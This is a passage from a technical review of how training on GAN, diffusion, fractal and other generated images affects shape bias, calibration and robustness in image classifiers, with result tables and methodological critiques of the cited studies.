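
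Bagad and colleagues also tested the three-headed classifier on other unusual images. It scored 11.8% on sketches, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24.1%, and 17.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, where the ordinary network scored 19.2%. The comparison is unfair to the method, because fine-tuning on the small dataset had cut its accuracy on normal photographs to 56.8%, against 75.6% for the ordinary network. But its accuracy was about a quarter lower than the ordinary network's on photographs and about half as high on sketches, which is a poor sign for a method meant to promote the use of shape.

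Sauer and Geiger acknowledge several limits. The pictures are less realistic than BigGAN's, as the lower Inception score indicates, although the blending sometimes improved on BigGAN, for example by removing surplus legs from elephants. When the object is small, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture image may be mostly sky. The system also needs pictures with one clear object in front of a background, unlike crowded scenes or medical scans. Training on the images changed which cue the classifier preferred but did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet, which Sauer and Geiger attribute to image quality. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) adds that the design requires knowing the number of factors beforehand, and that training a separate generator for each would be impractical.

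### Changing textures with diffusion models

A text-to-image model avoids much of this work because the user can request a different texture in the prompt. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to change textures this way and ran the cue-conflict test on the resulting classifiers. They took 9,600 training images of the test's 16 classes and made four new versions of each, using prompts that change the object's material, such as by turning it into a sculpture. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on the original and new images together.

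The new textures are materials a sculptor might use, rather than textures from other classes. For example, an elephant may be given a surface of stone, but not that of a clock. This makes texture less informative about the class without suggesting a wrong one.

Yuan and colleagues made the new versions in four ways. Text-only generation ignores the original picture. SDEdit starts denoising from a noisy version of the original, which keeps some of its layout. InstructPix2Pix is a version of Stable Diffusion trained to follow editing instructions. ControlNet adds a network that makes the generated picture follow an edge map of the original, so it comes closest to keeping the shape and swapping the texture. For comparison, they also searched Stable Diffusion's training data for matching web images, and tried older methods that alter images without a text-to-image model. The best of these older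 methods on this test was ACVC, which distorts pictures and mixes their styles with Fourier transforms.

| Source of the additional images | Shape bias | Accuracy on cue-conflict images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 18.8% | 81.8% |
| ControlNet (edges kept) | 37.4% | 21.9% | 84.1% |
| ACVC (no generator) | 40.8% | 29.3% | 81.1% |
| SDEdit | 44.5% | 31.5% | 85.9% |
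| InstructPix2Pix | 46.4% | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| Retrieved web images | 48.1% | 33.9% | 85.9% |
| Text only | 48.8% | 35.2% | 86.4% |

Each shape bias is one minus the texture bias that Yuan and colleagues report. The accuracy on cue-conflict images appears to be shape accuracy, with the shape class treated as the correct answer.

All four ways of using Stable Diffusion raised shape bias, and text-only generation nearly doubled shape accuracy. Unlike adding the counterfactual GAN images, most of them also improved accuracy on ordinary images, although the training set here was small enough that simply having more images was useful.

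Keeping the edges fixed helped least, though it should have helped most if the benefit came from pairing a known shape with a new texture. ControlNet even did worse than ACVC. Perhaps an edge map of a furry animal preserves too many lines of the fur, or perhaps the classifier gains more from seeing new elephants than from seeing the same elephant in new materials. The retrieved images point towards the second explanation, since real pictures from the web gave almost the same shape bias as text-only generation. When Yuan and colleagues extended their prompts to a broader range of textures, texture bias fell by a further 2.84 points. Their comparison includes no Stable Diffusion images with ordinary textures, the equivalent of Sauer and Geiger's ordinary GAN samples, so it can't separate the effect of the changed materials from that of the additional pictures.

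*3D-VirtFusion* (2024) guides the generator with depth instead of edges to produce varied objects for training 3D vision systems. One network estimates how far each part of a generated object is from the camera, ChatGPT writes texture descriptions, and ControlNet redraws the object to match both. A depth map contains no surface pattern, so it should avoid the problem with fur.

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Texturing Synthetic Data* (2024), however, compared diffusion-made textures with random textures on computer-generated objects and found that the diffusion images looked more realistic but were no better as training data. One suspected reason is that the diffusion model slightly altered the objects, such as the shape of a mug's handle, so the images no longer matched their annotations.

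## Abstract images from untrained GANs and fractals

The generators described so far learned from photographs, so their images show recognizable objects. In *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on generated images, most of which show only abstract shapes and patterns. A network can't learn to associate elephant skin with elephants from such abstract images. If training on them still changes a network's shape bias, the cause must be a more general property of the images, such as how much fine detail they contain.

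Networks can learn useful features from abstract images. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on 1.3 million such images, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to ImageNet. The network classified 38.12% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The same procedure gave 4.36% with an untrained network and 67.50% with one pre-trained on ImageNet.

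### The six sets of images

Five of the six sets come from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. Even with random weights it produces images, because its layers still turn random numbers into patterns of colour. Four of the sets use such untrained networks, which Baradad and Wulff's team designed:

- Random uses StyleGAN2's default starting weights. A trained StyleGAN2 adds noise at each layer to create fine detail, but the default settings leave this noise out, so the images are smooth.
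- High-frequency puts the noise back and replaces the random filters in each layer with wavelets, which are small filters that pick out edges and ripples.
- Sparse concentrates the noise in some parts of the image, because detail in photographs is also uneven.
- Oriented uses the same wavelets for all outputs of a layer, which creates visible lines and streaks.
- Shaders comes from a StyleGAN2 trained on abstract computer graphics. Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, collected about 21,000 short graphics programs, called shaders, from Twitter and the website Shadertoy.
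- Fractals contains geometric patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales.

Each set has 95,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, although the paper's appendix gives 125,000 for the fractals.

The GAN images have no class labels, so the networks learned from them by self-supervision. Training takes two random crops of an image, alters both, and rewards the network for giving them similar embeddings, which are the lists of numbers it computes for images before its final layer. Crops of different images should get different embeddings. To test what the networks had learned, Benarous and colleagues froze them, attached new final layers, and trained only those layers for two passes through Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small photographs.

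### Measuring shape bias with nearest neighbours

The usual cue-conflict test needs a classifier that can answer "cat" or "elephant", and a network trained on ripples and fractals can't. Benarous and colleagues therefore compared embeddings:

1. The network computes an embedding for each of the 1,200 test images that contain a conflict.
2. For each image, the procedure finds the five closest embeddings among the other 1,199 (K = 5).
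3. It predicts the image's shape class from the shape labels of these five neighbours, and separately predicts the texture class from their texture labels.
4. Shape bias is the number of images with a correct shape prediction, divided by the number with a correct prediction for shape or texture.

These scores can't be compared with the percentages from the usual test, partly because each image gets two predictions and can count for both cues. Suppose the shape prediction is correct for 300 images and the texture prediction for 600, with 100 images in both groups. Shape bias is then 300/800 = 0.375, and the same formula gives 0.75 for texture, so the two no longer add up to one.

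The neighbours also make the task easier, because the 1,200 images reuse 160 object photographs and 48 textures. On average, each photograph appears in seven or eight images and each texture in 25, though Kim and colleagues point out that the reuse is uneven. The five nearest neighbours of an image of a cat with elephant skin may all contain the same patch of skin, or the same cat in the same position. A network can match these without having learned general features of elephants or cats.

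Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier nearest-neighbour test by leaving out every image that shared a source with the one being classified. Their results show how much the method matters. The last column of the table gives shape matches divided by the total of shape and texture matches. The usual score comes from the same networks with retrained final layers.

| Network and training task | Usual shape bias | Shape matches (neighbours) | Texture matches (neighbours) | Shape share (neighbours) |
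|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labelled photographs | 29.8% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-50, labelled photographs | 21.9% | 4.3% | 60.5% | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50, predicting image rotation | 32.3% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN (a GAN-based task) | 31.9% | 15.9% | 34.9% | 31.3% |

The nearest-neighbour score is higher than the usual score for AlexNet, far lower for two of the ResNets and about the same for the third, so no simple correction could convert one score into the other.

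Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found a similar discrepancy. They compared the embedding of each conflict image with those of two other images, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the shape match was more similar only about 2% of the time, compared with a shape bias of about 20% on the usual test.

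Embeddings can also contain information that a network doesn't use in its decisions. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify shapes from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and it was right for 66.2% of held-out conflict images. The network itself classified only 16.3% by shape. A nearest-neighbour score therefore shows what makes images similar inside a network, but not which cue decides its answer.

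### Photographs as a baseline

Benarous and colleagues first applied their measurement to networks trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Shape bias rose during training in all the networks except the self-supervised ResNets. Training with labels gave the ResNets a stronger shape bias than self-supervision did, but it had no such effect on the transformers.

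The two transformers differ only in how finely they divide the image. The one with an 8 by 8 grid of patches had a clearly higher shape bias than the one with a 16 by 16 grid, perhaps because the smaller patches in the 16 by 16 grid emphasize local detail.

The ResNets had a higher shape bias than the transformers, whether they were trained with or without labels. This is surprising, since transformers have tended to rely less on texture than CNNs in other studies. Benarous and colleagues cite a transformer trained on more than four billion images that reached a shape bias of about 87%. The reversal may be due to the small models and images, or to the new measurement.

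On the usual test, how training alters the images seems to affect texture bias more than whether the images have labels. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that most self-supervised networks have a strong texture bias, much like supervised ones. The bias was weaker for SimCLR, a self-supervised method that blurs its training images and changes their colours. Its networks made 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions by texture. Hermann and colleagues traced this exception to the alterations. Their SimCLR network had a shape bias of 37.0%, and a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%.

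Benarous and colleagues did not alter all six abstract sets in the same way. They only flipped and randomly cropped the fractals, but used a different procedure, taken from Baradad and Wulff's team, for the GAN images. This makes the sets harder to compare, because some of the differences in shape bias may come from the alterations.

### Smooth images gave the highest shape bias

For the main experiment, Benarous and colleagues trained the two ResNets and the coarser-grid transformer for 100 passes through each abstract set. Shape bias generally started higher than it had on photographs, then fell during training on all six sets.

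Self-supervision alone can't explain the fall, because the same transformer had gained shape bias from training on unlabeled photographs. Benarous and colleagues suspect that the abstract images lack diversity. The training task may also contribute. Two crops of an abstract image often share a pattern but no outline, so a network can match them by texture, whereas two crops of a cat photograph are more likely to share part of the cat.

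The networks could have started with high values without having learned anything about shape. Tartaglini and colleagues found that ResNet-50s with random weights slightly preferred the shape match on the original conflict images. They suspected that such networks respond to overlapping pixels, since the conflict image and its shape match show the same outline in the same place. If so, the values may have fallen later partly because the networks learned to tell textures apart. But this wouldn't explain the transformer's fall, because untrained transformers preferred texture in the same experiment.

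At the end of training, the Random set produced the highest shape bias, followed by Fractals and then Shaders. Among the other three sets, shape bias was higher for images that looked more like natural ones. Random doesn't fit this pattern, because its images are statistically the furthest from photographs. Benarous and colleagues suggest that its smooth images contain so little high-frequency detail that a network can't learn much about texture from them.

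Measurements of the images support the first half of this explanation. In photographs, the strength of the waves that make up an image falls with their frequency f, roughly as

strength ∝ 1/f^α, with α usually between 0.5 and 2

Baradad and colleagues found in 2021 that most of their abstract sets fell within this range, but default StyleGAN images did not.

A high shape bias can therefore mean that the training images had little texture to learn from, since fewer correct texture predictions raise the ratio. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for the shape bias of classifiers trained on diffusion images. Doshi and colleagues found across 86 networks that removing texture from the backgrounds of the test images also raises shape bias scores.

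Smoothness is a plausible but untested explanation for the Random set's high shape bias. Benarous and colleagues judged the smoothness by eye and didn't report shape accuracy and texture accuracy separately. Smoothness can't be the only cause of high shape bias, because the fractals came second and their patterns continue down to very small scales. A direct test would be to blur the other five sets before training and see whether their shape bias rises.

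The networks' ranking by accuracy in classifying Tiny ImageNet photographs differed from their ranking by shape bias. Those trained on Random no longer stood out, and those trained on Shaders did best, which Benarous and colleagues attribute to the diversity of the Shaders set.

The accuracy ranking may not hold at a larger scale, though. Baradad and colleagues reported in 2022 that a ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million images reached 35.19% accuracy on ImageNet when the images came from a StyleGAN2 trained on the shaders, and 38.12% when they came from Oriented. The shape bias results may also change with larger images, because much of an object's surface texture is lost at 64 by 64 pixels.

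### Shape bias as a gauge of diversity

Benarous and colleagues propose another use for shape bias, as a measure of how diverse a dataset is. They start from the finding that neural networks tend to learn simple, low-frequency patterns before fine detail. A network trained on few images may overfit, memorizing details that don't generalize, including high-frequency texture. Adding images should reduce overfitting if they really differ from the old ones. As a dataset grows, then, shape bias should rise if the images are diverse and stay about the same if they are repetitive.

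They tested this with 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images in Tiny ImageNet and four of the abstract sets, using a ResNet-18 and the transformer with the coarser grid. On Tiny ImageNet, shape bias rose with the amount of data. On the abstract sets it hardly changed:

- Fractals reached its highest score with 25% of the images.
- Sparse reached its highest score with only 5%.
- Shaders scored about 0.5% lower with a quarter of the images than with all of them.
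- Random scored about 1.1% lower with a quarter than with all.

Benarous and colleagues conclude that the abstract sets lack diversity of shape. This is plausible, and other results also suggest that extra images from the same source add little. When Baradad and Chen's team generated new shader images throughout training, the network saw 200 times as many different images, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 44.83% to 45.24%. Adding new shader programs helped much more, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

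The experiment is weak evidence for the gauge. Only Tiny ImageNet showed the expected rise, and Benarous and colleagues assumed it was diverse rather than measuring its diversity. It is also the only set of photographs, so the rise might reflect its similarity to the test images. Shaders is supposedly the most diverse of the abstract sets, yet its score rose no more than Random's. The differences between the abstract sets are too small for the gauge to rank them.

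Networks trained on fewer images also received fewer updates. Benarous and colleagues averaged the scores from the 50th pass through the data onward. By that point, a network with 5% of the images had received about a twentieth as many updates as one with the full set. Shape bias generally rose during training on Tiny ImageNet, so some of its increase with more data may come from longer training.

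In 2021, Baradad and colleagues measured diversity more directly. They used a pretrained network to turn images into features, then measured how widely each dataset's features were spread. They also measured recall, the share of the variety in real photographs that a dataset covers. Recall correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet photographs (r = 0.83).

Benarous and colleagues present shape bias as an alternative to measures based on a pretrained network, which they say inherit the biases of the network's training data. But the cue-conflict images also depend on a pretrained network. Hermann and colleagues note that the style transfer that produced them uses features from a CNN trained on ImageNet.

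## Classifiers trained only on Stable Diffusion images

Images of ripples and fractals don't show the objects a classifier must recognise, so a network trained on them still needs photographs before it can classify anything. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can generate labelled pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a classifier can learn them without photographs. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) call models trained only on generated images "synthetic clones". They ran the cue-conflict test on four clones and nine models trained on photographs, and also measured calibration and performance on damaged and unfamiliar images.

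The clones mostly had a stronger shape bias than comparable models trained on photographs. However, changing the prompt wording affected the score far more than switching from photographs to generated images did in the best-matched comparison.

### The clones and their baselines

The four clones differ in how they learn and in how their prompts came about:

- SynResNet50 is a ResNet-50 that Mert Bülent Sarıyıldız and colleagues trained on 1.2 million images. Each prompt joins a class name, a broader term from WordNet and a type of place, so it might read "tabby, domestic cat inside kitchen".
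- SynViT-B is a vision transformer from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. Its prompts were the bare class names.
- SynCLR learned without class labels from 600 million images. A language model expanded a concept from WordNet or Wikipedia into a longer prompt, and Stable Diffusion made several images from each prompt. Training rewarded the network for giving images from the same prompt similar embeddings.
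- SynCLIP, also from Fan and colleagues' study, learned as CLIP does, by matching 371 million generated images with their captions.

Five of the baselines are supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, a transformer with the same design as SynViT-B. Three are self-supervised: DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3. The ninth is an OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million captioned photographs.

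Before testing SynCLR, Singh and colleagues gave it a new final layer and trained that layer on ImageNet photographs, so the tested model was not trained only on generated images. SynCLIP doesn't need this step because it can compare an image directly with the written class names.

Singh and colleagues took the clones from other research groups and the baselines from a public library, so the training recipes were not matched. This is a weakness in a study of shape bias, because Hermann and colleagues more than tripled a ResNet-50's shape-bias score by changing only the training recipe.

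### Results on the cue-conflict test

Singh and colleagues found that the clones favoured shape, although there was some reason to expect them to favour texture. GAN images tend to contain artefacts in their high-frequency detail, and diffusion images contain fainter ones, which a network might learn to use. SynCLIP nonetheless had the highest shape bias of the thirteen models, and SynViT-B scored higher than every supervised or self-supervised model trained on photographs. SynCLR scored about the same as MoCo v3, despite having learned from 500 times as many images. SynCLR's final layer may be partly responsible, since Sauer and Geiger found with their three heads that the final layer alone can change the preference substantially.

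Singh and colleagues say in the text that SynViT-B was trained on about 1 million images, but a table in the paper lists 16 million. The larger number is almost certainly right, because SynViT-B classified 50.96% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and they report 51% for a version trained on 16 million images but 44% for one trained on 1 million.

They also write that SynCLIP is more shape-biased than all other models. This is true of the thirteen models, among which SynCLIP scored 0.58 and SynViT-B scored 0.56. But another version of SynViT-B, which appears only in their later experiments on prompts, scored 0.71.

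### Prompts and dataset size

Those experiments compare ViT-B classifiers trained on images generated from three kinds of prompt. The simplest kind is the class name alone. The second adds a caption that the model BLIP-2 wrote for a real ImageNet training photograph, as in "Tench, a man holding a fish" (a tench is a fish). The third inserts the class name into one of 80 stock phrases called CLIP templates, such as "a photo of the large tench".

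Shape bias by prompt and number of training images:

| Prompts | 1 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Captions | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| CLIP templates | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

With 1 million training images, close to the size of ImageNet, the shape-bias score ranges from 0.33 to 0.57 depending only on the prompts. Training on Stable Diffusion images therefore has no single effect on shape bias. Singh and colleagues don't list the score of the ViT-B trained on photographs alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether the classifiers trained with captions favour shape more than that model does.

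Singh and colleagues think that captions and templates make clones more robust because more descriptive text yields more diverse images. Diversity alone can't explain the shape bias, because captions gave the lowest shape-bias scores at every size. The kind of diversity probably matters. Captions vary the scene but tie it to what ImageNet photographs usually show, so cats still have fur and fish still have scales. The CLIP templates, which OpenAI wrote to test its own model, also ask for sculptures, sketches, tattoos, origami and plastic toys. An origami tench has a tench's outline but not its skin. Yuan and colleagues deliberately used such prompts to raise shape bias. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation by removing those templates from the list.

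Shape bias rose between 1 and 4 million images with all three kinds of prompt and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues saw a similar bend in how well the classifiers learned. Up to about 4 million images, the loss L on real photographs fell with the number of images D as a power law,

L ∝ (1/D)^k

where a larger k means that additional images help more. Beyond 4 million the curve flattened, and they suspect that ViT-B is too small to benefit from more. They also trained for more steps on the larger datasets. Longer training raised shape bias for Hermann and colleagues without any new images, so it may account for part of the rise here.

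At 16 million images, the three classifiers compare as follows on the other measures:

| Prompts | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Accuracy kept under corruption | Unfamiliar images accepted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Captions | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CLIP templates | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

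"Accuracy kept" is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The last column is the share of images from outside ImageNet's classes that the classifier wrongly identifies as belonging to one of those classes.

Caption prompts gave the best accuracy, the lowest ECE and the lowest shape bias. Their advantage is partly unfair because each caption describes a photograph from ImageNet's training set and so carries information about what such photographs look like. Template prompts gave the highest shape bias and the best resistance to corruption, but the worst detection of unfamiliar images.

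Calibration seems to follow accuracy more closely than it follows shape bias. The classifier trained on 1 million images from captions had an accuracy of 0.50, a shape bias of 0.33 and an ECE of 0.25. The one trained on 16 million images from class names had almost the same accuracy, 0.51, but a shape bias of 0.56 and an ECE of 0.28. Its calibration was slightly worse despite its much stronger shape bias. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that more shape bias doesn't always mean better calibration.

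### CLIP models trained on real, generated and mixed images

The CLIP models offer the fairest comparison between photographs and generated images, because Fan and colleagues trained one version on each kind with the same number of images. They say both sets were based on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. However, Singh and colleagues describe the prompts as captions that a language model wrote about a concept and a place, so the text in the two sets may not have matched. Fan and colleagues also trained another version on a random mixture of both kinds, with the same total number of images.

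| Training images (371 million) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ECE | Accuracy kept under corruption | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Generated | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The model trained on real images already made slightly more than half of its decisions by shape, as other strong caption-trained models do, so most of SynCLIP's shape bias can't be due to the generator. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) suggests that shape bias comes from learning to match images with text, since CLIP models moved towards texture after ordinary fine-tuning but kept their shape bias when fine-tuning still paired images with text.

 

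The remaining difference of 0.06 is small but fairly consistent. With 64, 128, 256 and 371 million images, the models trained on real images scored 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, and those trained on generated images scored 0.54, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58. The mixed models' scores vary more, at 0.54, 0.51, 0.56 and 0.60. Each score comes from a single training run and at most 1,200 test images. If a model made 700 shape-or-texture decisions, chance alone would give its score a standard error of about 0.02, and somewhat more because the test images share their sources. The mixed model's lead over the one trained only on generated images is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

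Adding photographs did not remove the shape bias, although it largely did with Stylized-ImageNet. However, the CLIP models had much less shape bias to lose, since even training on photographs gave them a shape bias of 0.52.

Singh and colleagues conclude that training on generated images, either alone or mixed with real ones, produces more robust models than training on real images alone. Their results support this only for the mixture, which did at least as well as real images on every measure in the table. The model trained only on generated images had lower accuracy and a higher ECE than the model trained on real images, and it lost far more accuracy under corruption.

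### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images

Singh and colleagues computed ECE with 20 bins on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on two harder sets. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are unusually difficult for classifiers.

Singh and colleagues describe the clones as mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R. This overstates the calibration of the supervised clones. SynViT-B has an ECE of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.51. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but if the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 0.79. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues say that supervised clones lag behind in calibration.

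On ImageNet-A the clones were poorly calibrated despite their preference for shape. The models trained on photographs also did badly, but generally less so. Singh and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion was trained on many ordinary photographs and cartoons from the web but few images like those in ImageNet-A. A clone learns only from what its generator produces, so its training images may never show an object's rarer appearances. ImageNet-A is hard for many reasons besides unusual surfaces, so the result is only indirect evidence about objects such as a cat with strange fur.

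A classifier has to choose one of its classes even when a picture shows none of them, and ideally it does so with low confidence. Singh and colleagues tested this with two collections of scenes, SUN397 and Places365, and the nature photographs of iNaturalist. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass and counted how many outside images also passed. On average, 76% passed for SynViT-B, compared with 59% for the ViT-B trained on photographs. For SynResNet50, 86% passed, compared with 60% for its counterpart trained on photographs.

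The table summarizes the same test using AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that the classifier is more confident on a random ImageNet image than on a random outside image, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The corruption column is an average over ten kinds of corruption.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy kept under corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
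| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 66.1% | 0.86 |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 33.5% | 0.70 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 69.7% | 0.84 |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 49.8% | 0.74 |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 70.8% | 0.87 |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 62.0% | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 66.8% | 0.76 |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 42.6% | 0.72 |

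SynCLR is the exception among the clones, with an AUROC slightly above MoCo v3's. It had by far the most training images, and its final layer was trained on ImageNet photographs, which would help it tell ImageNet images from others.

### Why the clones cope badly with corruption

Geirhos and colleagues had hoped that a stronger shape bias would make networks more robust, but the clones are a clear counterexample. SynViT-B has a stronger shape bias than the ViT-B trained on photographs, yet it keeps 49.8% of its accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur, snow or compression, while the photograph-trained model keeps 69.7%. SynResNet50's accuracy falls from 42.9% on clean images to 5.1% under shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light.

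Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of flawed images in the generated training data. Real photographs include grainy, blurred and badly compressed ones, so a network trained on them has already been trained on mild forms of the damage, while Stable Diffusion mostly produces clean pictures. The mixed CLIP model fits this explanation well, since it kept 52% of its accuracy, as much as the model trained only on real images, while the one trained only on generated images kept 31%.

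The classifier trained with CLIP templates may be a second case. The templates include requests for blurry, pixelated and JPEG-corrupted photos. This classifier kept 54% of its accuracy on the five corruptions, compared with 42% for the classifier trained with class names and about 65% for the ViT-B trained on photographs. If the requests for degraded photos caused the improvement, they closed only about half of the gap between the class-name classifier and the ViT-B.

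These results agree with those of Mummadi and colleagues, who found that robustness came from variety in the training images and not from shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats the idea that shape bias causes robustness as unproven.

Adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to mislead a particular model, also reduce the clones' accuracy more. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, SynViT-B kept 17% of its accuracy, compared with 36% for ViT-B, and SynCLIP kept 4%, compared with 13% for CLIP. But MAE, which learned from photographs, kept only 1%, so the training method also matters.

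### Varied shapes or poor textures

Singh and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the clones' shape bias. Stable Diffusion may generate objects in widely varied shapes, which helps a network learn shape well. Or its images may vary too little in texture, which leaves the network with little except shape to rely on. Singh and colleagues cite Benarous and colleagues for a similar result, but the comparison is loose because those images were abstract and shape bias fell during training on them.

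Separate figures for shape accuracy and texture accuracy could show which of these interpretations is correct, but Singh and colleagues report only the ratio. Kim and colleagues, among others, doubt that the ratio is reliable.

Evidence from other studies favours the second explanation. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, 2026) generated training images for 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They then trained some classifiers on only the layout of each image and others on only small patches. The patch classifiers fell much further behind their counterparts trained on photographs than the layout classifiers did, which suggests that the generators reproduce structure better than texture. More detailed prompts improved the structure but hardly helped the texture.

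Networks trained on images with poor textures may still be able to tell textures apart. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation*, trained a ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion images and then adapted it to a set of texture photographs. It scored 69.0%, compared with 70.0% for a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet photographs. The gap was much larger on ImageNet itself, where the two networks scored 45.8% and 76.2%. A clone may therefore keep usable texture features but give them less weight, as other networks did in earlier experiments.

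Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make images whose CLIP features match the class names, hoping to remove misleading regularities. They report that networks trained on these images relied less on texture in the cue-conflict test than networks trained on photographs. They used the same training settings for every dataset, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between SynViT-B and its baselines. But they modified the generator, so the result doesn't show how training on ordinary Stable Diffusion images affects reliance on texture.

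All of these shape bias scores are for classifiers trained on images from the Stable Diffusion family. There appears to be no published cue-conflict score for a classifier trained on images from newer generators such as FLUX or Qwen-Image. Images from newer generators may look better but be worse training data. In experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs recognized 73.0% of the test photographs. When the training images were instead generated from class names, it recognized 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022), 19.3% with FLUX, and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (released in 2025). The classifier trained on Qwen-Image scored 97.9% on new images from the same generator, so it had learned to recognize those images well, but they covered a very narrow range.

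If poor texture raises shape bias, classifiers trained on images from newer generators could have even higher shape-bias scores, but a high score would mean little if the classifier recognized one photograph in ten.

### Retrieved photographs as the missing control

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned pictures from the web, while the supervised baselines were trained on ImageNet. SynViT-B's training images therefore differ from its baseline's both in being generated and in deriving from a different, much larger collection. Either difference could explain its shape bias. Training a classifier on real LAION pictures of the same classes would separate the two explanations.

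Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, ran this control for accuracy. They start from a principle of information theory, the data-processing inequality. If a generator G learned only from a collection L, its images can't contain more information about a task T than L does:

I(T; images from G) ≤ I(T; L)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The prompts can also add information, as they do when they contain captions of ImageNet photographs.

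Geng and colleagues collected two sets of training images for each of five classification tasks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated one set from prompts written by a language model. The other set consisted of LAION-2B images whose captions contained the class name or whose CLIP embeddings were close to that of the class name. In both sets, they kept the 30% of images that best matched their labels according to CLIP. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set, at least three times for every dataset size.

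The retrieved images did as well as the generated ones or better on every task. The gap was widest for aircraft models, where accuracy rose from 64.9% before fine-tuning to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. On ImageNet, when the model classified without a retrained final layer, fine-tuning on generated images lowered its accuracy, while fine-tuning on retrieved images raised it. Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft images also made the results worse, unlike mixing real and generated images in Fan and colleagues' CLIP models.

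To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which leaves most of the content in place but introduces the generator's artefacts. For aircraft, any amount of added noise lowered accuracy. For ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached half its maximum strength. Even at that strength, the altered pictures were better training data than fully generated ones. Artefacts therefore account for only part of the gap, and the rest comes from what the generated pictures show, such as an airliner with the wrong number of engines.

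Geng and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and they left robustness to future work. The closest equivalent of their control for shape bias is a small experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which retrieved web images raised shape bias almost as much as images generated from text alone. Those images only supplemented a set of photographs, but the result suggests that much of the generator's apparent effect may come from the web images it was trained on. Training a ViT-B on a million retrieved LAION images, in several separate runs, and comparing its shape accuracy and texture accuracy with those of SynViT-B would show whether this is true for Stable Diffusion.

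## What diffusion models keep and lose of shape and texture

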